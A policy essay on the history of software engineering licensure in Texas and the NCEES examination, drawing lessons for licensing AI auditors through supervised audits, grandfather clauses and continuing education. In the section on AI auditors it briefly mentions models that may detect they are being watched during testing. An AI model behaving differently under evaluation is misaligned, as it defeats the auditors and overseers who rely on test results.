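In June 1998 the Texas engineering board recognised software engineering as a separate discipline. For almost four decades before that, the state had licensed people who worked on software under other headings, such as electrical or control-system engineering. Speed (1999), who had been the board's executive director, explained in *What Do You Mean I Can't Call Myself a Software Engineer?* that so many people were calling themselves software engineers that the legal limits on the word "engineer" could become a hardship for them.

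No software examination existed, so the board relied on experience. An applicant needed a suitable degree and 16 years of engineering work, or an accredited engineering degree and 12 years. Applicants also needed nine references, five of them from licensed engineers. Once a national examination existed, passing it would reduce the experience requirement by eight years, to the usual four for someone with an accredited degree.

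The licence covered less than its name suggested. Software that controlled machinery or a power system counted as engineering, but a bank's accounting software generally did not, and a consultant who sold it as "software engineering" broke the law by using that label. By 2011 the board's own description of the field had grown to include financial systems, user interfaces and networks, as Laplante, Kalinowski and Thornton noted in *A Principles and Practices Exam Specification to Support Software Engineering Licensure* (2012).

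Accounts differ on how long Texas kept this arrangement. According to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), the board closed the experience-only route in 2006, after which candidates had to pass an examination in another discipline. Laplante and colleagues say Texas stopped licensing software engineers in 2009 to wait for a national examination.

### ACM refuses to help

The Texas board asked two professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, to help decide what an examination should measure. ACM appointed an advisory panel in March 1999, but two months later its governing Council voted to oppose licensing as premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. In June 2000 ACM withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society. *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers* (White and Simons,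 2002) explains that the Council thought the committee had become too closely associated with promoting PE licences.

The advisory panel had disagreed about this. Some members expected states to license software engineers whatever ACM did, and thought it better to help them. The majority feared that ACM's help would lull people into thinking that somebody knew how to assure public safety. According to *Not Now, Not Like This*, an article defending the Council's decision, several Council members also suspected that engineering bodies, which collect fees from the people they license, saw software as a good source of growth. ACM was not disinterested either, since some of its members were consultants who would have needed the licence.

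ACM then set up a task force on safety-critical software, meaning software whose failure could cause unacceptable losses such as deaths. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson chaired it. The members included a specialist in certifying aircraft software, an executive from a maker of implantable medical devices, a lawyer who was also an expert on software testing, and an ethicist. They met safety regulators, supporters of licensing, NSPE, and the head of the group that provides the PE examinations. In *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, Knight and Leveson (2002) reported the task force's unanimous conclusion that a PE licence would be neither practical nor effective in protecting the public.

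### The argument against the licence

The advisory panel asked the Texas board why it wanted to license software engineers, and the board's representatives answered that it was to assure public safety. The panel took this literally and asked whether any test could show that those who passed would never write a dangerous program and could approve other people's designs as reliably as structural specialists approve buildings. It concluded that no such test existed.

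"Never" is an unreasonable standard, and no engineering examination meets it. The panel had a better point about approving designs. An engineer can check a building against a building code, but *Not Now, Not Like This* pointed out that software had no such codes, nor even the vocabulary to discuss whether a program was structurally sound, so a licensed software engineer who approved a program would be giving little more than an opinion.

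An examination also needs an agreed body of knowledge, and the task force found none for safety-critical software. An IEEE committee was trying to write down what every software engineer should know, but it had deliberately left out knowledge specific to safety-critical systems. Researchers had done relatively little to test which techniques worked, so Knight and Leveson expected it to be hard to agree on what to include.

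Even with agreed knowledge, the format of the examination would have been a problem. Knight and Leveson wrote that NCEES had moved to multiple-choice questions after candidates challenged subjective marks in court. Each question therefore needed one correct answer and others that were demonstrably wrong. They doubted that such questions could test skill in safety-critical software. The doubt seems reasonable, since an engineer often has to choose between imperfect designs, none of them demonstrably right. But the format was not quite as fixed as they suggested, since NCEES still had panels of engineers marking essays for its structural engineering examination in 2016–17.

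Candidates would also have had to pass the FE examination, whose entire morning session then covered general engineering subjects such as chemistry, fluid mechanics, statics and thermodynamics. Few computer science students took courses in these subjects, and learning them would have left less time for software. NCEES would create an FE examination for a discipline only if at least 100 accredited departments taught it, and the task force knew of no accredited software engineering degree in the country. This objection was the most practical and the easiest to fix, but the FE examination still had no software version in 2016–17.

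Knight and Leveson also pointed out that virtually everyone who wrote safety-critical software could have ignored the licence, because the industrial exemption covered company employees. They saw a dilemma in the passing score as well. Nobody would accept a demanding examination, because it would exclude many people from an occupation that was short of workers. An examination of minimum competence would be acceptable but would do little for the quality of the most dangerous systems. This argument underrates a minimum standard, which can do some good if people who fall below it are doing the work. The task force gave no figures on how many such people there were.

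They also worried about liability. Courts had refused to hear malpractice claims against software engineers because theirs was not a licensed profession. A licence would remove that protection, and juries and insurers might then decide what counted as good engineering.

The task force proposed looking at other ways to protect the public, including government oversight, better education and "independent inspection and certification of software". Independent inspection is close to what AI auditors do. It avoids some of the trouble of licensing the people who build software, but it requires a way to tell which inspectors are competent.

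### What supporters replied

Dennis Frailey supported licensing and thought many of the objections amounted to saying that a licence guaranteed nothing. In *Licensing Software Engineers*, Frailey (1999) replied that the same is true of a degree, years of experience or even a mathematical proof that a program is correct, yet people rightly value all of them. He expected licensing to force the field to organise its knowledge. He also warned that if computing societies stayed away, legislators would listen to somebody else, and described a state senate that had heard mainly from a trade school lobbyist before passing a bill to let trade schools award engineering degrees.

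His reply answers the demand for certainty well. It is weaker on timing, because a state that licenses people before the field's knowledge is settled may turn away good candidates for not knowing things that do not matter.

Phillip Laplante, a software engineering professor who chaired the committee developing the national examination, tried to show that the knowledge was settled enough. He and his colleagues asked software professionals, reached mostly through IEEE, NSPE and Texas board contacts, to rate the importance of 186 activities and areas of knowledge from 0 (none) to 4 (very important). Of these, 152 averaged at least 2.5. The resulting exam plan had 80 questions on nine subjects, including 14 on working out a system's requirements and 12 on safety, security and privacy.

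The survey had 323 complete responses from 4,386 working email addresses, or about 7 per cent. People who cared about licensing were probably more likely to answer. The survey also measured something narrower than the ACM task force had asked about, because engineers can agree that testing is very important and still disagree about how much testing makes a pacemaker safe.

David Parnas, a Canadian software engineering professor who had long favoured licensing, thought the search for a body of knowledge was a mistake. Parnas (2021), in *Software Engineering*, argued that such a list would be huge, quickly out of date and full of facts about particular tools. He would instead license people using a short list of lasting capabilities. This fits safety work better than a list of topics, but it makes the problem with multiple-choice questions worse, since capabilities are harder to test on paper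 than knowledge. Parnas also conceded that the field had failed to agree on a list of capabilities, and that accreditation and licensing bodies could not do their jobs without one.

Ontario's engineering regulator avoided some of these difficulties in 1999, according to a note by Keri Schreiner printed with Speed's article. It let software practitioners without an accredited engineering degree qualify through written examinations or extra experience. They had to know a common core and three of seven specialist areas, and pass an examination in law and ethics.

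### The national examination

NCEES approved a software engineering examination in 2009, after ten state boards had written in support. IEEE-USA co-sponsored it with help from the IEEE Computer Society, NSPE and the Texas board. Mitch Thornton, a member of IEEE-USA's licensure committee, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Licensing Software Engineers Is in the Works* that the exam would test basic knowledge, not mastery.

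The exam's supporters made bold claims about demand. NCEES cited an IEEE Computer Society survey in which two-thirds of software engineers working in the industry supported a licensing exam. NSPE said the exam would give thousands of software engineers a path to a licence. In *Safe and secure software systems*, Laplante predicted that at least ten states would require licences for certain software engineers by 2013, and probably all states within a few years.

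The examination ran once a year from April 2013 to April 2019. NCEES confirms the often-quoted total of 81 candidates, but that figure covers only the five sittings up to 2017. Nineteen people registered for April 2018, and NSPE says 17 of them were approved. For April 2019, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Texas Principles and Practice of Engineering Examination by Discipline* lists eight people due to take the software examination in that state, against 1,230 for civil engineering. Seven of the eight turned up, and four passed. The final national total was therefore probably a little over 100.

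NCEES ended the examination because too few people were taking it. It had fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings, which led to the usual review. A committee reviewed the examination in January 2018, considered whether candidate numbers were likely to rise, and recommended ending it. The board of directors agreed in February, and the last sitting was in April 2019.

Low candidate numbers triggered the review but did not make closure inevitable. The nuclear examination had only 25 first-time candidates in 2016–17, against 15 for software, and it still exists. The committee apparently saw less prospect of growth in software. Tim Miller, the NCEES director of exam services, told NSPE that people who were not taking the FE examination would probably not take the PE examination, and that it was hard to attract candidates if state boards were not regulating software engineering.

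Supporters continued to back licensing. Aaron Collins, an engineering dean on IEEE-USA's licensure committee, advised software engineers to take the computer engineering examination instead, which includes software design, quality assurance and computer security. He admitted that many competent software engineers lacked the background for the FE examination. A later opinion article, IEEE-USA InSight's *Get Software Right*, still called for licences and complained that the country had "all but ignored, and then abandoned" them.

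### Why so few people took it

Parnas blames the absence of what he calls demand-side legislation, which reserves certain products or services for licensed people. Without it, he thinks, progress on licensing software developers is "almost inconsequential". Texas law banned unlicensed software engineering, but the ban did not cover most developers, and customers did not have to require a PE's seal. The ten boards' support for the examination did not commit them to requiring anyone to take it, a difference Laplante seems to have overlooked in his forecast.

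Other branches of engineering support this explanation. According to Knight and Leveson, about 40 per cent of civil engineers had a PE licence in 2001, but only 10 per cent of electrical engineers did. Civil engineers more often produce plans that a licensed engineer must authorise and a state agency must approve. The industrial exemption matters a great deal, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because 2,057 people took the electrical power examination for the first time in 2016–17 even though electrical engineers in industry can also use the exemption. Some power engineers work for employers or clients who need a licensed engineer's approval, but software engineers almost never did.

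The lack of settled knowledge in software engineering explains less about how many people took the examination. NCEES was able to write one, and 73 per cent of first-time candidates passed it in 2016–17. People will take even a poor examination if their work depends on it. Doubts about the field's knowledge probably did harm earlier, by giving ACM a reason to oppose licensing and legislators a reason not to require it.

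Two-thirds of software engineers in a survey favoured a licensing examination, but fewer than twenty a year sat it. Take-up had also been low in Britain, where software engineers could become chartered, a voluntary status with the same standing as in civil engineering. Trevor Burridge, a freelance consultant writing alongside Speed, argued that few engineers applied because employers did not ask for chartered status, and that employers did not ask because so few engineers had it.

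Few software engineers obtained the licence, most likely because it gave them access to almost no work they could not already get, and the FE examination made it hard to obtain. Opposition within the profession mattered mainly because it made a legal requirement to hold the licence less likely. That requirement never came, so nobody knows how many software engineers would have qualified if they had needed to.

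### What is different for AI auditors

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to buy an audit every year, which will give AI auditors a legally required source of work that software engineers lacked. But a developer can comply by hiring a firm with no licensed auditors, so a licensing examination introduced under the present law might attract as few people as the software one did. The law already requires a lead auditor to sign the audit report, whereas software had no comparable document for a licensed engineer to seal. A legislature could therefore close the gap fairly easily by requiring the lead auditor to hold a licence.

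Warden (2026), in *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation*, suggests that software engineers create their own voluntary accreditation, perhaps through ACM, and promote it as a mark of excellence. The British experience gives little reason to expect this to work unless employers begin to ask for the accreditation. Schneier (2024), in *Licensing AI Engineers*, cites a law journal article that proposes a mandatory licence for anyone who builds commercial AI products. That would create the demand that voluntary schemes lack, but the proposal covers people who build AI rather than those who audit it, and most of ACM's objections would apply to it too.

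The employer exemption is a smaller obstacle for outside auditors, who sell their services to others, as the consultants covered in Texas did, but it remains a large one for evaluators employed by developers. The FE examination need not be an obstacle. White and Simons wrote that under the law software engineers could get a licence only by becoming PEs. A state that created a separate licence for AI auditors could test applicants on statistics and evidence instead of thermodynamics.

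ACM's objection about knowledge applies at least as strongly to AI. Laplante found hundreds of software professionals who broadly agreed on which topics mattered, but experienced AI auditors still disagree about how to test a model that may detect it is being watched. An auditor's licence, however, has to show only that the holder can judge evidence and admit what is missing, which is easier than showing that someone can build a safe system. The public might still read a licensed auditor's signature as a promise that the model is safe, just as ACM feared people would misread a software engineer's licence.

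It isn't clear whether AI auditors want a licence. The evaluators' letter of September 2026 did not propose one. The software survey shows that stated support can be unreliable, and a better test would be to offer a trial examination and count how many people take it.

Even a compulsory licence might not attract enough candidates. If ten developers met the Illinois threshold and each audit needed one licensed lead auditor, ten people could sign every report in the state. Some competition and spare capacity would require more auditors, and other laws might add work, but the first examinations could easily draw fewer than 50 candidates, the number below which NCEES reviews an examination. A state would have to plan for that from the start by funding the examination and choosing a format that can work with a small group, such as an audit with planted faults.

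## Supervised experience

Engineers spend most of the time between their degree and their PE licence doing supervised work. An audit with planted faults could show whether a candidate for an AI auditor's licence has learned the job, but the candidate would still need a place to learn it first.

### What engineering boards count

NCEES's *Model Law* (2023) requires four years of progressive engineering experience after the degree. "Progressive" means the work gets harder and the engineer's responsibility grows. An engineer who repeats one routine calculation for four years may have only a year of qualifying experience.

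Under an older edition of NCEES's *Model Rules*, a set of detailed regulations for boards to adopt, a sales job counts as experience only if it required engineering principles, and teaching counts only at an advanced level. A PE should supervise the work. Applicants who had no such supervisor must explain why the board should accept their experience, and may submit the credentials of the unlicensed person who supervised them. This exception matters in manufacturing, where an engineer's boss often has no licence because of the industrial exemption. NCEES's members revisited the exception in 2025.

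The *Model Law* reduces the required experience to three years for applicants with a master's degree in engineering, and to two for those with a doctorate who have passed the FE examination. The degree must be relevant to the applicant's field, and applicants cannot get credit for both study and work done in the same months. For boards that admit people without an accredited engineering degree, NCEES recommends requiring more experience, with six years for a degree in engineering technology, eight for one in a related science such as physics or mathematics, and twenty for no degree at all. Many AI evaluators trained in mathematics or physics, so they would fall into the eight-year group on this scale.

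### What the years are meant to teach

Minnesota Rules' *Qualifying Experience Defined* calls for experience that teaches applicants to make sound judgements with what they learned at university and prepares them for responsible charge. The Washington Administrative Code's *Work experience records* is more specific, requiring applicants to work under direct supervision while making independent decisions, such as which alternatives to consider and what to recommend. Supervision and independence are compatible because the supervisor can catch a bad decision before it reaches the public.

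A written examination cannot reproduce supervised experience, because candidates are given the problem and the facts. Suppose a trainee tests whether a model can help with dangerous biology, and the model scores poorly. An examination can test whether the trainee knows what might explain the low score. In a real audit, the trainee may have two days left and a developer waiting for the report, and must choose between accepting the score and asking for more time to see whether the model can do better. A senior auditor can ask for the trainee's reasons, overrule the decision if necessary, and review it again when later results come in.

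The number of years is a crude measure of this learning, because some jobs involve hard decisions every week and others almost never do. Boards therefore also have to look at the work the applicant did.

### How boards check the claims

Applicants describe their own work, and other people confirm it. The older *Model Rules* call for five references, at least three from PEs or others acceptable to the board who know the applicant's engineering experience personally. Relatives and current board members cannot give references, and the replies are confidential so that referees can be frank. Minnesota instead requires every supervisor to verify the experience, according to a comparison by the Wisconsin Legislature.

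Boards do turn people down, but they can also defer an application, which delays the applicant's career without ending it. In December 2024 the Alabama Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors (2025) denied an engineer's application. After he appealed and met with the board in February, it replaced the denial with a deferral so that he could gain more progressive experience.

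Still, a board mostly sees descriptions of work written by the applicant and confirmed by people the applicant chose. To make these descriptions more informative, NCEES adopted a common format in 2025 in which engineers show increasing responsibility and depth of knowledge across several categories. A 2026 committee proposed calling the format a "professional competency profile", the term used abroad, and drafted a version for surveyors that begins with a page or two on each job. The format makes it easier to spot a candidate who has done only one kind of work, but it does not correct exaggeration.

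Old experience is harder to verify and may no longer be relevant. The Wisconsin Administrative Code requires four years of experience within the ten years before the application. The same NCEES committee recommended that engineers normally report at most ten years of experience in the NCEES Record, and NCEES is modernising that part of the Record (NCEES, 2026).

### Taking the examination first

Candidates once had to finish their experience before taking the PE examination. According to NCEES, about 36 jurisdictions now let them take it earlier, a change that boards call decoupling. Georgia joined them in May 2025 by deleting the word "subsequently" from its statute, as the law firm LGWM Law explains. Candidates there still need the same education, examinations and experience. In some states that kept the old order, candidates avoided it by taking the examination elsewhere.

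Separating the examination from the experience requirement lets people take the examination while they still remember their coursework and find gaps in their knowledge without waiting four years. But a pass no longer implies that the board has approved someone's experience, so the board must rely on the later review alone to judge that experience.

Boards have been stricter about experience candidates have not yet gained. The NCEES committee considered letting candidates count expected work when they book an examination held only once a year. It rejected the idea because nobody can know whether the work will be good enough or whether the candidate will still have the job.

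AI auditors should probably take a written examination early too. Places on real audits will be scarce, and giving one to somebody who cannot interpret a failure rate would waste it. The practical examination should come at the end, when it can test what the candidate learned on those audits.

### Admitting the first auditors

When a licensing law first takes effect, there are no licence holders to supervise the first candidates. Engineering laws generally solved this with a grandfather clause. For a limited time, people already in practice could get a licence without an examination by showing a record of engineering work and good character. The clause kept public works going and let competent engineers keep their livelihoods. It also made the laws easier to pass, since established engineers would have fought a law that might put them out of business.

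Weak engineers could get the same licence as good ones and keep it for the rest of their careers. They could then supervise and vouch for newcomers, passing on bad habits. Established practitioners also had a reason to favour strict rules for later entrants, who would compete with them.

Experience can still replace an examination in some states. The Iowa Administrative Code (2025) lets engineering graduates skip the FE examination if they have ten years of satisfactory work beyond the experience required for a licence. Texas similarly relied on experience when licensing its first software engineers.

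AI auditors cannot offer records that long. METR began in 2022 as a project of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, so even someone who has evaluated models there from the start has only about four years of experience. References would also be weak evidence. If a board refused references from recent colleagues, some good candidates might have nobody to ask, because the field has only a few hundred people.

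A better grandfather clause would give experienced evaluators a provisional state licence that expires, perhaps after three years, unless they pass the practical examination. They could supervise in the meantime, and the public register should show who has passed. Some respected people would object to being tested, and one or two might fail, which would be embarrassing but useful to know. The examiners would have to come from outside the candidates' organisations, perhaps from abroad, because otherwise the founding group would be marking one another's work.

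### Access decides who gets trained

A young civil engineer can learn at any of thousands of firms, but someone learning to audit a frontier developer needs to see unreleased models, internal test results and unredacted risk reports, which developers show to very few outsiders. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the access an evaluator gets shapes the entire method. Someone who has only prompted a finished product has not practised the same job as someone who has read a developer's training records.

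If the law required experience with deep access, the few organisations with such access would decide who could enter the profession. The developers they work with would also have a say, because they can limit how many outsiders see confidential material and reject particular people on security grounds. Some rejections would be justified, but a developer could also keep out a trainee who had embarrassed it, and an evaluation organisation that depended on the developer's goodwill might not object.

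A legislature could loosen this control by building on Illinois law, which already entitles the annual auditor to the materials it reasonably needs. The legislature could add a right to bring two trainees, bound by the same confidentiality rules as the auditor, and require the developer to give the regulator written reasons for refusing a trainee. Each audit would then include training places that did not depend on private negotiation.

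The organisations themselves may not be ready for trainees. Surveyors in Oregon ran into this problem after years of promoting their profession. Aimee McAuliffe, who runs the state's surveyors' association, told NCEES that young people were interested but drifted away because small firms had no system for bringing them in and training them. Her association used a grant to pay for a handbook on running internships. An evaluation nonprofit with thirty employees and a deadline could easily have the same problem.

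Clients would gain a lot from better evidence of auditors' experience. Shea Brown, who heads the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that an auditor's LinkedIn profile can sound amazing, "but have they ever really done any of this?" Brown sells such audits and Fathom campaigns for independent verification, so both benefit if buyers worry about this. The question is still fair, and a record of supervised work would be better evidence of experience than a certificate from a multiple-choice exam.

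### Experience inside AI developers

Evaluators who work for AI developers have the best access to frontier models, so a rule that ignored their experience would exclude some of the strongest candidates. But if all of that experience counted, a person might qualify as an outside auditor without ever having worked independently of a developer.

Supervised experience creates fewer conflicts of interest in engineering because most engineers don't inspect their former employers. A chemical engineer who trained at one plant and now designs pipes for another has no conflict. A former OpenAI evaluator who audits OpenAI may own shares in the company, have friends there, or want to defend past decisions, which is why AB 1405 and similar laws have conflict-of-interest rules. Those rules can keep the evaluator off that audit, but auditors don't learn from them how to question a developer's evidence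 from outside the company.

Developers also see less of an auditor's work than they may realise. Their evaluators can ask a colleague for a missing log or rerun a test overnight. An outside auditor has to notice that the log is missing, request it, and decide what the report can claim without it if the request fails. A sensible rule would count developer experience towards part of the requirement and have the candidate complete the rest elsewhere.

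### Four years in a young field

A four-year requirement would suit AI auditing badly even if there were enough supervised positions. A trainee who started in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, would be finishing now and would have spent the first year on models that could do little unsupervised work. The general habits of a good auditor would still be useful, but much of the technical practice would be out of date.

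A long wait also favours people who can afford it. Evaluators can often earn far more at a developer, so they may leave during four years as a junior auditor. But a short requirement might let someone through who has never seen an audit go wrong. Engineering projects can take years, and the four-year period is partly meant to let young engineers see the results of their decisions. An AI audit may take only weeks or months, so an auditor could complete several in two years.

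### Counting audits

A board could therefore require completed audits instead of years. One version would ask for six over roughly two years:

- two audits of a developer's compliance with a law or its own safety framework
- three tests of a model, covering at least two kinds of risk
- one review of a developer's risk report

The trainee would lead part of at least two of them, write the findings for that part and defend them to the senior auditor.

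For each audit, the trainee would record the question, their own share of the work, the hardest decision they made and what they would do differently. The senior auditor would check this record against the working files and sign it. A reviewer from another organisation would then read a sample of the records on the audit firm's premises, so that confidential material stays there. The outside review matters because a firm that wants more licensed staff has a reason to approve its own trainees.

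Candidates could do at most two of the six audits while working for a developer. Everyone would have to complete at least one under a senior auditor at a second outside organisation, to see whether the habits of their first workplace were good practice or only local custom. A developer's employee would need to spend about a year away from the company to finish. Developers could pay into a common fund for these placements, since candidates paid directly by their old employer would still depend on it financially.

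Auditors of ordinary management systems, such as those for quality control, have used a similar count. The 2002 edition of ISO 19011, the international guidance on such audits, suggested that trainees complete four audits within three years, totaling at least 20 days, under someone competent to lead an audit team. To become team leaders, they would complete three more, totaling at least 15 days, acting as leader under supervision. This was in addition to several years of ordinary work experience.

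The minimum number of days is worth copying, because otherwise candidates could fill their logs with tiny audits. The separate count for leading a team is also worth copying, because leading is a different skill from helping. But the 2011 edition of ISO 19011 dropped the fixed numbers and left more to the judgement of whoever manages the audits. Candidates may learn less from four easy audits than from one difficult one, and a count doesn't reflect that difference. The AI log has the same weakness, which is why a reviewer should read the records and the practical examination at the end should be kept.

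Candidates for an American architect's licence record their experience in hours rather than cases, and they need 3,740 hours across six areas of practice, from managing a project to overseeing construction. Requiring all six areas stops a firm from keeping a trainee on one task indefinitely, but time spent watching counts as much as time spent making decisions. Since November 2025 the scheme has given full credit for experience up to a year old and 75 per cent for anything older, according to AIA Miami's *NCARB Announces Architectural Experience Program Updates*. AI auditors would need a similar incentive to record their work promptly, while the supervisor still remembers who did what.

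### How many auditors this could train

The number of audits is likely to limit training more than the number of supervisors will. Suppose ten developers meet the Illinois threshold when its audits begin in 2028. Each developer has one compliance audit, two outside model tests and one outside review of its risk report every year, and each of these has room for two trainees. Over two years, that gives 40 training places on compliance audits, 80 on model tests and 40 on reviews.

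| Kind of audit | Places in two years | Needed per trainee | Trainees the places allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | 40 | 2 | 20 |
| Model test | 80 | 3 | 26 |
| Risk report review | 40 | 1 | 40 |

Compliance audits run out first, so only 20 people can train at a time. Two groups would finish by the end of 2031, and a third would be halfway through at the end of the fifth year. That makes 40 new auditors in five years, or 30 if a quarter of the trainees drop out and nobody replaces them.

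A small change to the rules would double this. Trainees could do one compliance audit at a company that uses AI, such as a bank or a hospital group, and one model test on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and examine without the developer's permission, leaving only one compliance audit, two model tests and one review to do at a frontier developer. The same places would support 40 trainees at a time and produce 80 auditors in five years, or 60 after dropouts. If only five developers met the threshold, all these totals would halve.

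Supervisors would be scarce, but there would probably be enough. If each supervised two trainees, the stricter rules would require ten supervisors and the looser ones twenty. If one in ten of the 200 or more people who signed the evaluators' letter could supervise, there would be enough under either set of rules.

The load on each organisation is more worrying. METR and Apollo Research, another nonprofit evaluator, each had no more than a few dozen employees in 2025. If five organisations of 30 people shared the trainees equally, each would have four under the stricter rules and eight under the looser ones. Eight trainees would be equal to more than a quarter of an organisation's staff, which is a lot to supervise while also finishing audits. Government bodies could take some of the trainees. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, and a placement there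 would also count as time outside the developers.

Thirty to sixty new auditors would be enough to lead the annual Illinois audits and most of the other frontier work assumed here, but not to examine every hiring tool and medical model in the country. That work would need its own supervisors and logs. None of the new auditors would qualify before the end of 2029, so if Illinois required a licensed lead auditor from the start, the people admitted under the grandfather clause would have to sign every report for the first two years.

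## Continuing education and the pace of change

An auditor who qualified in 2029 could go on signing reports for thirty years. Engineering boards already license people who passed their last examination decades ago, and most try to keep them up to date by requiring a set number of hours of continuing education.

### What engineers must do

NCEES (2024) sets a standard of 15 professional development hours (PDHs) per calendar year. At least one must deal with ethics, and engineers cannot carry extra hours into the next year.

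States may set their own rules. In *Survive a Continuing Education Audit*, PDH-Pro, a company that sells courses to engineers, counts 42 states that require continuing education, most of them requiring 10 to 15 hours a year or 30 every two years. NSPE (2014) listed Connecticut, Hawaii and the District of Columbia among the places with no requirement. Florida requires 18 hours every two years, according to its rule on *Demonstrating Compliance; Audits; Investigations* (2024). Oklahoma licensees can choose between the NCEES standard and 30 hours over two years, with up to 15 carried over, as the State of Oklahoma's *Licensees choosing to use the NCEES Calendar Year Continuing Professional Competency* explains.

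These differences are a nuisance for anyone licensed in several states. John Greenhalge, who runs Ohio's board, estimated in NCEES's newsletter that more than 22,000 of the state's 30,000 engineers and surveyors might have to meet more than one state's requirements. In 2025 NCEES's members changed the model rules so that a board can accept the hours an engineer completed for their home state, if that state's requirements are close enough to the NCEES standard.

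An hour in a course or seminar normally earns one professional development hour (PDH). The 2016 edition of the NCEES *Model Rules* also gave 10 PDHs for a patent or a peer-reviewed paper, 2 for a year of active work in a professional society, up to 3 for outreach, and double credit for teaching a course for the first time. Texas also counts reading trade magazines. Some of these activities are worthwhile but do little to keep an engineer's knowledge current.

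Apart from the ethics hour, engineers mostly choose their own subjects. NCEES's policy manual says that the rules should recognise "the autonomy and strong ethical standards of licensees". A few bodies want tighter limits. NCSEA (2014), which represents structural engineers' associations, recommends that at least 8 of the 15 hours cover structural topics. By contrast, an NCEES committee proposed in 2026 that people with more than one licence decide how to divide their hours, where the rules had required at least a third in each profession.

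Renewal does not require a new examination. Some courses end with a quiz, but it may be very easy to pass. PDH-Pro's *Engineering Ethics* (2023) is a one-hour course with a pass mark of 70 per cent and unlimited retakes for a year. The company lists the course as approved in 40 states. Greenhalge once came across a correspondence course on the structural analysis of Noah's Ark, and warned against requirements that waste engineers' time and money "just to check a box".

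Engineers who have left the profession are the most likely to have to take the PE examination again. The 2016 rules required it of anyone who wanted to return after three years without a current licence anywhere, apparently because that long an absence put their competence in doubt. But an engineer who stayed licensed for thirty years and attended the cheapest available courses would never have to take another test.

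### How boards check the hours

Engineers keep their own continuing education records. According to the Iowa Legislature (2026), engineers in Iowa report their hours at renewal and must keep the evidence for two years. The board there may review anyone at random or after a tip-off. North Carolina also relies on random checks, according to NCBELS's *CPC Requirements*.

Alabama's licensing board checks engineers' continuing education hours before it renews their licences. Bob Herbert, the board's chief special investigator, told NCEES that engineers who are short of hours cannot renew until they have completed 30. The board used to check after renewal and investigate any shortfall as unethical conduct. Illinois asks engineers for documentation of their hours and refers the worst cases for sanctions.

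These checks can detect false claims of attendance, but not whether someone who sat through 15 hours of lectures learned anything, because the certificate of completion is the same either way.

### Whether compulsory education improves work

Most of the research is about health workers. Main and Anderson (2023), in *Evidence for continuing professional development standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, reviewed 37 studies and concluded that compulsory requirements motivate people to complete courses and improve their knowledge and behaviour. The individual studies only modestly support the claim about behaviour.

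One study compared 3,954 American doctors whose education requirements had changed with 15,609 whose requirements had not. Doctors under stricter rules moved from the 50th to the 54th percentile on a national examination. The gain was real but small, and the researchers could not link it to better treatment or healthier patients.

A study of 5,215 psychologists in Illinois is more discouraging. It found almost the same rate of complaints before and after the state phased in compulsory continuing education. The psychologists said they had learned more and become more effective, but nobody measured this objectively. Many clients of a mediocre psychologist never complain, so the study does not prove that the courses were useless.

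Narrow requirements may work better. A survey of about 1,760 dental hygienists found that they followed infection control guidelines more often in states that required training on them. Main and Anderson rated the study as low quality, and states that require the training may differ in other ways. Still, requiring training on one practice plausibly changes that practice more than letting people study whatever they like.

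In Ontario, researchers compared 942 doctors who had received complaints with 1,850 who had not. Those who took part in continuing education were less likely to have faced a complaint about the quality of their care. But conscientious doctors probably study more and also make fewer mistakes, so forcing careless doctors to take part might not have the same effect.

The teaching format seems to matter more than the number of hours. Main and Anderson found no direct evidence for any particular number. Lectures and conferences on their own did very little to improve clinicians' performance, while interactive teaching spread over several sessions did more. Online courses worked about as well as in-person ones. Another review, *Design, delivery and effectiveness of health practitioner regulation systems*, links education requirements to better skills and knowledge, but notes studies that criticise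 requirements for neglecting learners' needs. A rule that counts hours gives an engineer no reason to choose a demanding workshop over an easy lecture.

Comparable studies of engineers are hard to find, although states adopted their requirements at different times, which creates good conditions for one. According to NSPE, Georgia introduced its requirement in 1997, Florida in 2000, Idaho in 2009 and Delaware in 2013. A researcher could compare disciplinary cases or insurance claims before and after each date with those in states that had no rule. The study would need a lot of data because engineering failures are rare and can take years to appear. Until someone does such a study, the case for engineers' 15 hours rests largely on an analogy with doctors and dental hygienists.

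### A hundredfold change between renewals

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds half the time.

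Many engineering licences last two years. If the length of the tasks AI models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double 6.7 times in those two years, increasing about a hundredfold. In November 2026, the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours. On that trend, an auditor who renewed a licence that month would next renew it when models could complete tasks of 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

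The growth rate seems fairly reliable for METR's tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by no more than 10 per cent, which would put the two-year growth between 67-fold and 170-fold. The task lengths were much less certain. METR's original study found a slower doubling time of seven months (*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, 2026), which would still mean elevenfold growth over two years.

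Progress in ordinary work may be slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with the companies' own data on how they use AI. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Models also remain weaker where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So auditors who can design a good test are still needed.

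All these figures measure what models can do. They are only indirect evidence of how fast an auditor's knowledge goes out of date, which nobody has measured. An auditor's knowledge of statistics will stay useful however long the tasks become, but knowledge of which tests still work goes out of date sooner.

### Two kinds of test that lost their value

METR's own tasks are a good example. Its first set, from March 2025, had 170 tasks that took people between two seconds and eight hours. METR then enlarged the set in an update that its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls version 1.1. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones.

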